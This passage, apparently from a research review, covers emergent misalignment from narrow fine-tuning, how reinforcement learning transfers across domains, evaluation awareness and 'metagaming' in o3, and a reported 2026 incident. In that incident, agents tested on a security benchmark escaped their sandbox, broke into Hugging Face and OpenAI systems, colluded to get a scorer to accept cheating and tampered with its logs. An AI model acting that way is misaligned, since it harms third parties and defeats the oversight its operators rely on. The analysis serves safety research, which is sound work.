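| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

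The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Size doesn't predict the result here, but this doesn't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's finding about very large models, because none of these models has more than 70 billion parameters. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with good answers, those models showed almost no increase, so the content of the answers caused the increase in the others. Lost ability may explain part of Ministral's high score, but Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much ability and was far less affected.

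The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be due more to LoRA than to the model. The model has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers the LoRA correction did not reach the part that moves information between tokens. The researchers also trained each model only once per dataset, so another run could change the order.

### Models that see images

Emergent misalignment also occurs in models that handle both images and text, the kind on which EMMA and OpenVLA are built. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned the small model Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers to questions about them. They then tested it separately on questions about ordinary photographs and on written prompts about general subjects. Another model scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers.

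At a LoRA rank of 128, the average score was 70.7 for questions with images and 41.2 for text alone. At rank 8, the text score was only 1.2, but answers about images were already much worse than the original model's. A developer who tested only with text could miss most of the damage. Some of the harmful answers about images may be close to the training task, since ordinary photographs often show people. Despite the title, the model only answered questions and did not act as an agent.

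Misalignment increased with rank in this experiment, but a low rank doesn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 work in which a rank-1 update to a single table of weights misaligned a language model.

### Prevention and hidden misalignment

Developers can sometimes avoid misalignment by stopping fine-tuning earlier. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, models had on average acquired 93% of the trained skill before misalignment became significant. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early prevented misalignment and preserved at least 90% of the skill. This never worked for medical advice, where the skill and the misalignment developed together.

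Mixing in correct data also helps limit misalignment. Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code the bad share had to reach 75%. Below these levels, the model's answers to their test questions could show no misalignment, even though the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data were bad.

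Further training on correct data can reverse the misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1% in a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. Good health advice worked almost as well, but the model was more likely to keep writing insecure code than after training on secure code. The health data apparently suppressed the general misalignment but left more of the original training in place, much like the wrappers Jain and colleagues describe.

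*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three such remedies: mixing in good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts ask for the bad behaviour so that the model doesn't learn to produce it unasked. All three lowered the overall rate of misalignment, but some of the models that passed the standard tests were still broadly misaligned when a prompt contained a particular kind of context. With inoculation prompting, these triggers were hard to predict. A specialized system could therefore pass a general safety test and still behave badly in use if the requests it receives contain a trigger.

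## How reinforcement learning in one domain affects others

RL on coding problems may also make a model better at mathematics or at completing long tasks. Researchers call this transfer, meaning a change in performance on a kind of task that was not in the training. If RL reinforces habits that are useful for any kind of planning, training on a narrow objective could produce a broadly capable planner.

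### Learning from checked answers

Most of the experiments use RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For a coding problem, it runs tests. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight, and the checker gives each attempt a reward *R*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

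advantage = (*R* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts at a problem are right, the average score is 0.25, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

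The reward depends only on the answer, but training changes the probability of every token the model wrote to reach it. A successful attempt at a coding problem might include restating the request, splitting it into parts, trying an example and going back to fix a mistake. Training makes all these steps more likely. The model uses the same weights for other subjects, and the reward doesn't discourage it from checking its work in chemistry too. But training can also reinforce a trick that works only for one type of equation, or the answer format that the checker accepts.

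### Training on mathematics or code

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open RL-trained models with the same models before RL. They used 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, such as legal, medical and financial questions. Models whose RL used only code gained 9.49% on code and 15.44% on mathematics. Models whose RL used mathematics, code or both fell by an average of 0.27% on knowledge-intensive tasks.

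These figures are percentage points, the accuracy after RL minus the accuracy before it. Hu and colleagues also report relative changes. Across all 18 models, the average relative gain on tasks like the training data was 347%, mainly because one model had started near zero on several tests.

The same model largely determines the averages for code training, which include only three models. Their code scores changed by 4.61, −6.27 and 30.12 points. Their mathematics scores, calculated from the results for each benchmark, changed by about 8, −1 and 39 points. Without the third model, code training would seem to lower code scores slightly and raise mathematics scores by three or four points.

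That model went from 11.4% to 80.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But before RL it had already solved 49.6% of MATH-500, a harder test, so it was probably better at school mathematics than its first GSM8K score suggests. It may have failed to give its answers in the expected form, which RL on code could have fixed without teaching it any mathematics.

The average of −0.27 also combines large changes in both directions. After RL on mathematics and code, one model's accuracy at checking claims against tables fell from 64.2% to 7.1%. Another model's accuracy on the same test rose from 8.6% to 27.6% after RL on mathematics alone. Mathematics training sometimes appeared to damage coding as well. OREAL-32B's score fell from 65.2% to 10.4% on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, but stayed at about 72% on MBPP, a similar test. The drop on HumanEval therefore probably doesn't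 reflect a loss of programming ability.

Because the 18 models differ in many ways, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-intensive questions. The mathematics and code copies became significantly worse overall outside their own domains, and the knowledge copy did not improve significantly outside its own. The mathematics copy did improve on code, but its performance on knowledge-intensive tasks fell by more.

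The gap between mathematics and other domains widened with further training. After 100 steps of RL on mathematics, a model had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere. After 1,200 steps it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5. The starting model also matters, since Llama 3.2 3B gained 1.4 points outside mathematics in a version of the experiment.

Hu and colleagues think that skills transfer between mathematics and code because both require similar kinds of reasoning. To test this, they had one language model solve 1,470 tasks and another label each step of the solutions as planning, checking, carrying out an operation and so on. They then compared how often each kind of step occurred in two domains, using the Jeffreys divergence

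*J* = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*),

where *p* and *q* are the shares of one kind of step in the two domains and the sum covers all kinds. It is zero if the shares are identical. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-intensive tasks. This fits the transfer between mathematics and code. It doesn't explain why the copy trained on knowledge-intensive questions improved significantly at mathematics and got worse at knowledge-intensive tests.

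### Rewards compared with worked solutions

The training method also affects transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce a larger model's reasoning, using only solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned by RL that rewarded right answers. The table gives scores in percent.

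| Test | Original | Supervised | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (questions about planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only the RL copy also improved on all the other tests. Supervised training on mathematics made the model worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. RL moved the model's outputs less far from the original model's than supervised training did, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' work on forgetting. The tokens whose ranking changed most after RL were largely logical words such as "But" and "So", while supervised training also shifted many words unrelated to the task. A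 model that writes "But" more often may be catching more of its own mistakes, which would help in any subject.

The rise on ACPBench from 10.7% to 65.4% is weaker evidence than it appears that training on mathematics improves planning. The supervised copy improved just as much, so RL was not essential. The original model had not been trained as an assistant and scored just as low on simple questions about a conversation, so it may often have failed to answer in a usable form. ACPBench also tests only whether the model can answer questions about plans, not whether it can act on one.

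ACPBench also has a large effect on Huan and colleagues' main measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain on four reasoning tests outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. The RL copy scored about 80% on this measure, and ACPBench accounted for 87% of its summed relative gains on those four tests.

These results may be more favourable than those of Hu and colleagues because the models had different starting points. Qwen3-14B-Base had no post-training, so any training that taught it to reason in writing and end with a clear answer could help on almost every test. The small model in Hu and colleagues' experiment had already learned this from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, so RL on mathematics may have had less general skill left to add.

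### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Transfer may also depend on how much a model learned about the second subject in pretraining. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained general models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training problems came from other domains. Scores on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output improved meaningfully only when the model trained on those tasks.

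Cheng and colleagues point out that mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining data, while the other three kinds of task are rarer. They argue that RL in any domain can bring out skills a model already learned in pretraining, but that a model has to practise unfamiliar tasks to learn them. They selected the version of each model with the best average score on the tests, which probably makes transfer look somewhat stronger than if they had chosen the version in advance.

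They also found that removing problems of unsuitable difficulty from the training data improved performance in the training domain but harmed transfer to other domains. Models trained to excel at advanced mathematics did much worse elsewhere. A developer who focuses on performance in one domain may therefore get a narrower system, as Drexler would expect, though not necessarily one that plans less.

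### A coding agent that finishes its work

An agent has to take many actions, observe their results and decide when the job is done, whereas mathematics problems and short programs require only one answer. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, tested whether this skill transfers. They used RL to train Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter coding model, on 1,700 tasks. In 1,000 of these, the agent had to change an existing codebase, and in the other 700 it had to produce something using the command line.

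The agent never saw the tests that determined its reward. The reward was

*R* = share of the requested features that work, or 0 if any existing feature breaks.

An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 checks gets a reward of 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks something that worked before gets 0. Partial credit helps on hard tasks. If the reward depends only on complete success and each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of cases, and the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, training can still favour the attempt that came closest.

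Mehta and colleagues then tested the model on six outside benchmarks. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the change, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
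| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

SWE-Marathon is the benchmark least like the training. Each task requires an agent to build a complete system, such as a copy of an existing product, and allows up to ten hours. The model went from completing one of the 20 tasks to completing five, but with so few tasks and a single run, chance could explain the increase. The pooled results from all the benchmarks are much stronger evidence of improvement. They show a gain of 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. This calculation counts the two latest versions of Terminal-Bench once because they share most of their tasks.

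Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the necessary knowledge and that RL taught it "a way of finishing work". The original model's median failed run on DeepSWE still passed 86% of the tests for the requested features. In one case, the original model built almost everything requested but put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests. After RL, it put them where the request said and passed all 137.

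In another task, the trained model had to write a program that decompresses files, with no existing program to check it against. The model first wrote a compressor, used it to create test files, and checked that its decompressor recovered the originals. The training data contained no compression tasks, but it included many in which the agent had precise instructions, could not see the tests, and had to find its own evidence that its work was correct.

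These examples come from tasks that the model failed before RL and passed afterwards, so they show what changed on those tasks but not how often the model's habits changed overall. The researchers trained only one model in one way. Without a comparison run with a different reward or different tasks, they can't establish which features of the training produced the new habits. All three researchers work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks, so it would be useful for others to repeat the experiment.

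The benchmarks all consist of coding or command-line work, although some of the tasks concern science, security or media. Mehta and colleagues summarize a stronger case of transfer from earlier research by the same group. RL on long office tasks that required several software tools but no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. The gain is modest, but programming knowledge from the training tasks can't easily explain it. Keeping track of requirements and checking the result would help with both office work and code.

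In Carlsmith's account, a power-seeking system must be able to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. Training on tasks that last minutes or hours could strengthen this ability even if the tasks have nothing to do with power. In some of the examples, the trained model also considered in advance what its changes would break. This is closer to agentic planning than writing a business plan on request is, because the model chose its actions based on their expected consequences.

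Drexler expected strong optimization for a bounded task to remove modelling and search that the task doesn't need. RL did make this agent more efficient, cutting its median number of steps on DeepSWE from 150 to 98. But it also reinforced habits of checking and persistence that are useful well beyond the training tasks, so optimization can remove wasted effort without narrowing a system's skills.

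### Solving a problem once in many attempts

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives language models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. To separate the two, they measure pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose a test consists of two problems, A and B:

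| | Success on A, per attempt | Success on B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 55% | almost 100% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 50% |

RL has nearly tripled the ordinary score, pass@1. But with 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only one. The model therefore appears to have gained ability when measured only by pass@1, but to have lost some when measured only by pass@256.

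Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by RL solved more problems than the original models when both had one or a few attempts, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, coding and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before RL than after it. In another experiment, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256).

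Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read an original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems it had rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is even less likely to produce a program that passes every test. The researchers also found that, on two competition problems, the original model gave high probability to the RL model's solutions.

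They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to choose good reasoning it could already produce. By contrast, a model distilled from a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its original version, however many attempts each was given, presumably because the stronger model had supplied new ways of reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports their conclusion about RLVR, finding that RL changed the probabilities of a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

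### Replies to Yue and colleagues

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide newly acquired abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but may make the model lose rare solutions to other problems. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, most of the training was on problems the model could already sometimes solve. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

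Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but over time it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's on two difficult benchmarks.

This shows that a falling average doesn't rule out gains on particular problems, but it doesn't prove that RL created the ability to solve them. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time, so RL could have made such a rare success more common. The training on failed problems also suggests this. Each failed attempt received a reward of −1, without any comparison with the group, so training could only make the wrong solutions less likely, and the right solution had to come from the alternatives that remained.

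Chen and colleagues also developed a method that concentrates on problems the model hasn't solved. On the competition test AIME 2025, it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On their other three tests, it changed pass@256 by between 0 and 0.4 points. Its main benefit was therefore avoiding the losses that ordinary RL causes.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that most of its method's advantage comes from continuing to solve problems that the original model could solve. It recommends distinguishing between preserving rare solutions, making reliable ones more frequent, and discovering new ones, because a single reward for correct answers does not separate the three. Its evidence comes from one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

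Other experiments produced clearer gains at large *k*. Cheng and colleagues used RL to train models on a mixture that included artificially generated Zebra puzzles, in which the solver must work out from clues who lives in which house. Training increased the share of these puzzles that the models solved at least once in many attempts. Because the puzzles were artificial, the models were less likely to have learned to solve them in pretraining. But the result varied across tasks, model sizes and the settings used to sample answers.

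*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and uses RL to reinforce the new reasoning. The teacher contributes information that the model may have lacked, so these gains are compatible with what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

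The distinction between creating an ability and bringing out an existing one is least clear for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the probability of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the probability for each step to 0.95, the model will complete the task about once in 13 attempts. It can then do a task that was practically impossible for it before, without having learned any new kind of step.

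An agent that forgets fewer requirements and catches more of its mistakes can finish much longer jobs with the same knowledge, which could explain why Mehta and colleagues' model went from solving no tasks on Terminal-Bench 4 to solving five. Yue and colleagues, who studied problems with a single answer, suggest that training a model through many turns of interaction with an environment might take it beyond what the original model can do.

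RL can create abilities in some circumstances. The Sokoban agent started from random weights and learned to plan from rewards alone, although it needed a billion steps of training. The dispute is about the much shorter RL that developers apply to extensively pretrained models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the debate, concludes that RL makes models better at selecting answers where the original model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limits of the original model's abilities.

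### Rare abilities in specialized systems

If RL mainly brings out what the model learned in pretraining, a developer can learn a good deal about a future specialized system by testing the general model it will start from. She would have to test it many times, since it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand. Removing dangerous knowledge from the pretraining data would also remain effective after RL, because RL would have little of that knowledge to bring out.

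If RL creates abilities, neither precaution is enough. A general model that never makes successful long-term plans could start making them after training on code, and a filtered model could recover some missing skills by trial and error. Facts are harder to recover this way than skills. A coding agent can discover by experiment that checking its work helps, but it won't learn how a company chooses its directors by running tests on a program.

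RL could make a specialized system more dangerous even if it created no new capabilities. Suppose a model's attempts to break out of its computing environment succeed 2% of the time. It would need about 50 attempts on average, and its operators would probably notice some of the failures. If training on related coding tasks makes the same attack succeed most of the time, the model may need only one attempt. Pass@256 would show almost no change, because it was already above 99% before the training. For an agent acting in the world, pass@1 is often the more relevant measure.

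RL makes abilities more reliable when they help earn the reward. RL on code reinforces debugging, persistence and careful checking, and the experiments suggest that some of these habits transfer to other work with a similar structure. There is much less evidence that it improves reasoning about law, finance or institutions. But a coding model built from a general one could get its knowledge of these subjects from pretraining, and much of its ability to carry out long plans from practice at writing software.

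## Whether task training makes models more aware of their situation

Mehta and colleagues trained a coding agent without showing it the tests that determined its reward, so it earned more when it worked out what the tests would check. This kind of training could teach a model about graders, and perhaps that it is itself being trained or tested. Researchers look for such awareness in several ways and often get conflicting results.

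### What each measure can miss

One way to measure a model's awareness of its situation is to ask it questions with known answers. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 14,381 items, including 1,105 about the stage a model is in. A typical item shows the model the abstract of a scientific paper and asks whether it is seeing the text in pretraining, fine-tuning, a test or public use. Identifying the stage was the only ability on which the median model did better than people, among those the researchers compared.

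Researchers can also show a model a finished conversation and ask whether it came from a test. But either kind of question raises a possibility the model might not have considered otherwise, so a high score shows what the model can work out when asked. A low score may only mean that the model misunderstood the instructions.

A third method is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning without being asked. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. The count also depends on what qualifies as a mention. If a model receives a harmful request and writes "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", "they" may refer to a mischievous user rather than developers running an evaluation.

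Probes, which read a model's internal activations, can detect that a model recognizes a test even when it doesn't say so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, wrote 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluator. They used the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt as a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests. In each of six open models, the probe at the best layer rated a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random user's request over 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. However, benchmark questions also differ from users' requests in topic and style, so the probe may partly detect those differences.

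Heidari and colleagues then had another model score each answer from 0 to 3 for signs that its writer knew about the test. At least 93.9% of every model's answers scored 0. The probe barely predicted which prompts would produce the remaining answers, as the correlation between its readings and the scores never exceeded 0.19. Yet when the researchers pushed the activations of one model, Qwen3-8B, towards the "evaluator" side, its average score rose by up to 1.5 points. The internal signal can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested, although a model can have the signal without mentioning the test.

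### The missing comparison

The most direct test of whether specialization changes awareness would be to compare a specialized model with the general model it came from. No published study appears to have done this for coding, mathematics or medicine.

Li, Xu and colleagues tried to test two other specialized models: a version of Qwen3 fine-tuned for role-playing, and Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the choices of more than 60,000 participants in psychology experiments. Neither followed instructions reliably enough to be tested. The role-playing model answered a block-stacking puzzle in the voice of a menacing character, and Centaur, asked to choose between three options, recited the alphabet over and over. Low scores from such models would be evidence of poor instruction-following rather than low awareness.

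Comparisons between general models are a poor substitute. DeepSeek-R1, trained to reason with extensive RL, scored 69.9 on a combination of causal reasoning, planning and judging its own stage, while DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the same family, scored 49.3. But Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 40.5 with its reasoning mode on and 44.1 with it off. Much of this score also measures problem-solving ability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that evaluation awareness increases with size in several model families, so a large specialist could seem more aware than a small generalist because of its size alone.

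Cursor could run a cleaner test because it built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a general model. It could ask both models the same questions, count how often each mentions being tested without being prompted, and apply the same probe to both. Training another copy of Kimi K2.5 for just as long on varied tasks would show whether any difference came from the coding data or from more training.

### A rise during reinforcement learning at OpenAI

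The best evidence about task training comes from versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during RL that aimed to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) gave these versions alignment tests, which check whether a model will lie, cheat or hide its abilities. The share of answers in which the model's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% over the course of the RL, which had not included any alignment tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first published this result in 2025.

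On tests of difficult engineering work, this share stayed at zero. But on both kinds of test, the model reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded or monitored, even when the task described neither grading nor monitoring. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this *metagaming*. In an impossible coding task, for example, the model reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and o3 often used those terms interchangeably.

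The increase in mentions doesn't necessarily mean that the model became better at recognizing tests. If it never mentions a test that it hasn't recognized, then

share of answers that mention a test = *p*(recognizes it) × *p*(mentions it | recognizes it).

If the model recognized half of the alignment tests throughout, an increase from 2% to 20.6% would mean that it mentioned 41% of the tests it recognized, up from 4%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found evidence for this explanation. When they showed the model finished conversations and asked which were tests, its accuracy did not improve significantly over the same period. RL may therefore have made the model more inclined to think or write about tests without making it better at recognizing them.

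Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In one test, the model has to record measurements that exceed a limit and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. The share of its answers that included metagaming rose steadily during RL, although the reasoning stayed about the same length.

In another test, the model discussed its evaluation more when it had a reason to do badly on purpose. The researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that it would not be deployed if it scored above a threshold. Its reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over the course of RL. There was no such increase when they said instead that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. Both versions mention an evaluation, so a tendency to respond to that word can't explain the difference.

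Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. In the test with the measurements, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers to 2.7% and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the test with the threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the first test or only stopped writing about it.

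The experiment does not directly test narrow training. OpenAI does not break down the RL by subject, and o3 is a general model, so training on code alone might have a different effect. The researchers saw similar increases in more recent OpenAI models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites Anthropic's report that mentions of tests increased during the training of Claude Opus 4.5.

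### Remarks copied from other models

A model may also mention tests because its training text does. Researchers can check this with OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the training data and versions saved at every stage of training. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, gave these versions the same 444 harmful requests and counted how often their responses mentioned a possible test.

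At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's reasoning mentioned a test. The rate rose sharply when the developers fine-tuned the model on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. Those answers mentioned a test for 21% of the 6,735 safety prompts sampled from the data, so much of the increase was probably imitation.

The next stage, preference training, teaches a model to favour one of two answers to the same prompt. Mentions became much rarer, even though 8% of the preferred answers contained them, compared with 1.6% of the rejected ones. One commenter pointed out that this difference should have made mentions more common, so the fall remains unexplained.

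RL with verifiable rewards then raised the rate again, by about half on average and by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on the most realistic set of requests. Imitation is a weaker explanation for this stage, because the model learned from its own attempts rather than from another model's answers. But RL may have amplified a habit that the model had copied from DeepSeek-R1. Bharadwaj and Kirk did not have the attempts that RL reinforced, so they couldn't check how often these attempts mentioned a test.

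All 444 prompts were harmful requests or attempts to get around a model's safeguards, unlike those in o3's alignment tests. Some of the mentions may therefore be about users trying to trick the model, and a model needs less knowledge of its own situation to notice that.

### Describing behaviour learned in training

A specialized model might also be able to report what its training has made it do. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models could describe habits they had been trained to show but not to describe. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to choose risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and a third to get a conversation partner to say a secret word. They then asked the models questions that were not in the training data,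 such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

The researchers used very small LoRA updates, each of rank 1 and applied to a single layer. After training, the first model gave the answer that matched its new behaviour 100% of the time. The second, which started as the specialized coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, did so 85% of the time. The third did so 66% of the time for one secret word and 56% for another.

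A simpler mechanism than self-knowledge could produce these answers. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed vector (a list of numbers) to a model's activations had nearly the same effect as fine-tuning. If the vector strengthens ideas connected with risk, the model will be more likely to choose a risky gamble and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. It wouldn't need to represent itself as having that habit. The vectors for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated, and neither worked well for questions about the other, so the researchers found no general ability of models to observe their own behaviour.

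Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested models' self-knowledge by asking them to predict how often they would, for example, misuse a tool or lie under pressure. The models' predictions about themselves were no more accurate than their predictions about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' self-descriptions also predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own self-description did. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but the improvement did not extend broadly to other kinds of behaviour, and the fine-tuning also changed the behaviour being predicted.

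A coding model may therefore correctly describe its code as insecure without understanding its own dispositions. That description may still be a useful warning, since it reveals something about the training that an ordinary test might miss.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with reduced safeguards and in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorized channels, gained internet access, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI described these actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

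METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the models' attack. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026), found that it seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the benchmark's scorer worked. Early reports had suggested instead that the models were looking for the answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the benchmark and did not know they were hacking.

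Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation for Redwood, reports that about 1,200 agents were working in separate environments. Within four hours, they had developed a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then cooperated for several days to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with its logs. At least one agent refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious, so some of the models could recognize an attack.

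The investigation can't show which training produced this behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. But OpenAI traced the behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR has since called for companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced those motives. It also reports that Anthropic has described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

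The breach shows that a narrow task may not limit what an agent will do to complete it. The agents' assignment covered only the benchmark, but the score depended on software, logs and networks outside it. These agents ran on general models, so the breach isn't evidence about systems trained from scratch on one domain.

### Three explanations and how to test them

Agents that go beyond their task might be strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense, meaning they plan with an understanding of how access, computing power or continued operation would help them. They might instead only be seeking a higher score, because RL rewarded whatever raised scores. Or they might be imitating stories, research papers and other models' answers in which an AI outwits its testers.

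The first two explanations overlap. Agents that break into other systems to learn about a scorer resemble Carlsmith's electrical grid AI, which would be seeking power if it hacked other computers just to improve its routes. If the agents broke in because they predicted what access would let them do, they were planning with at least a limited understanding of power. An agent that wanted only the score would have little reason to keep its access after the test, so it would matter a great deal whether they had other goals.

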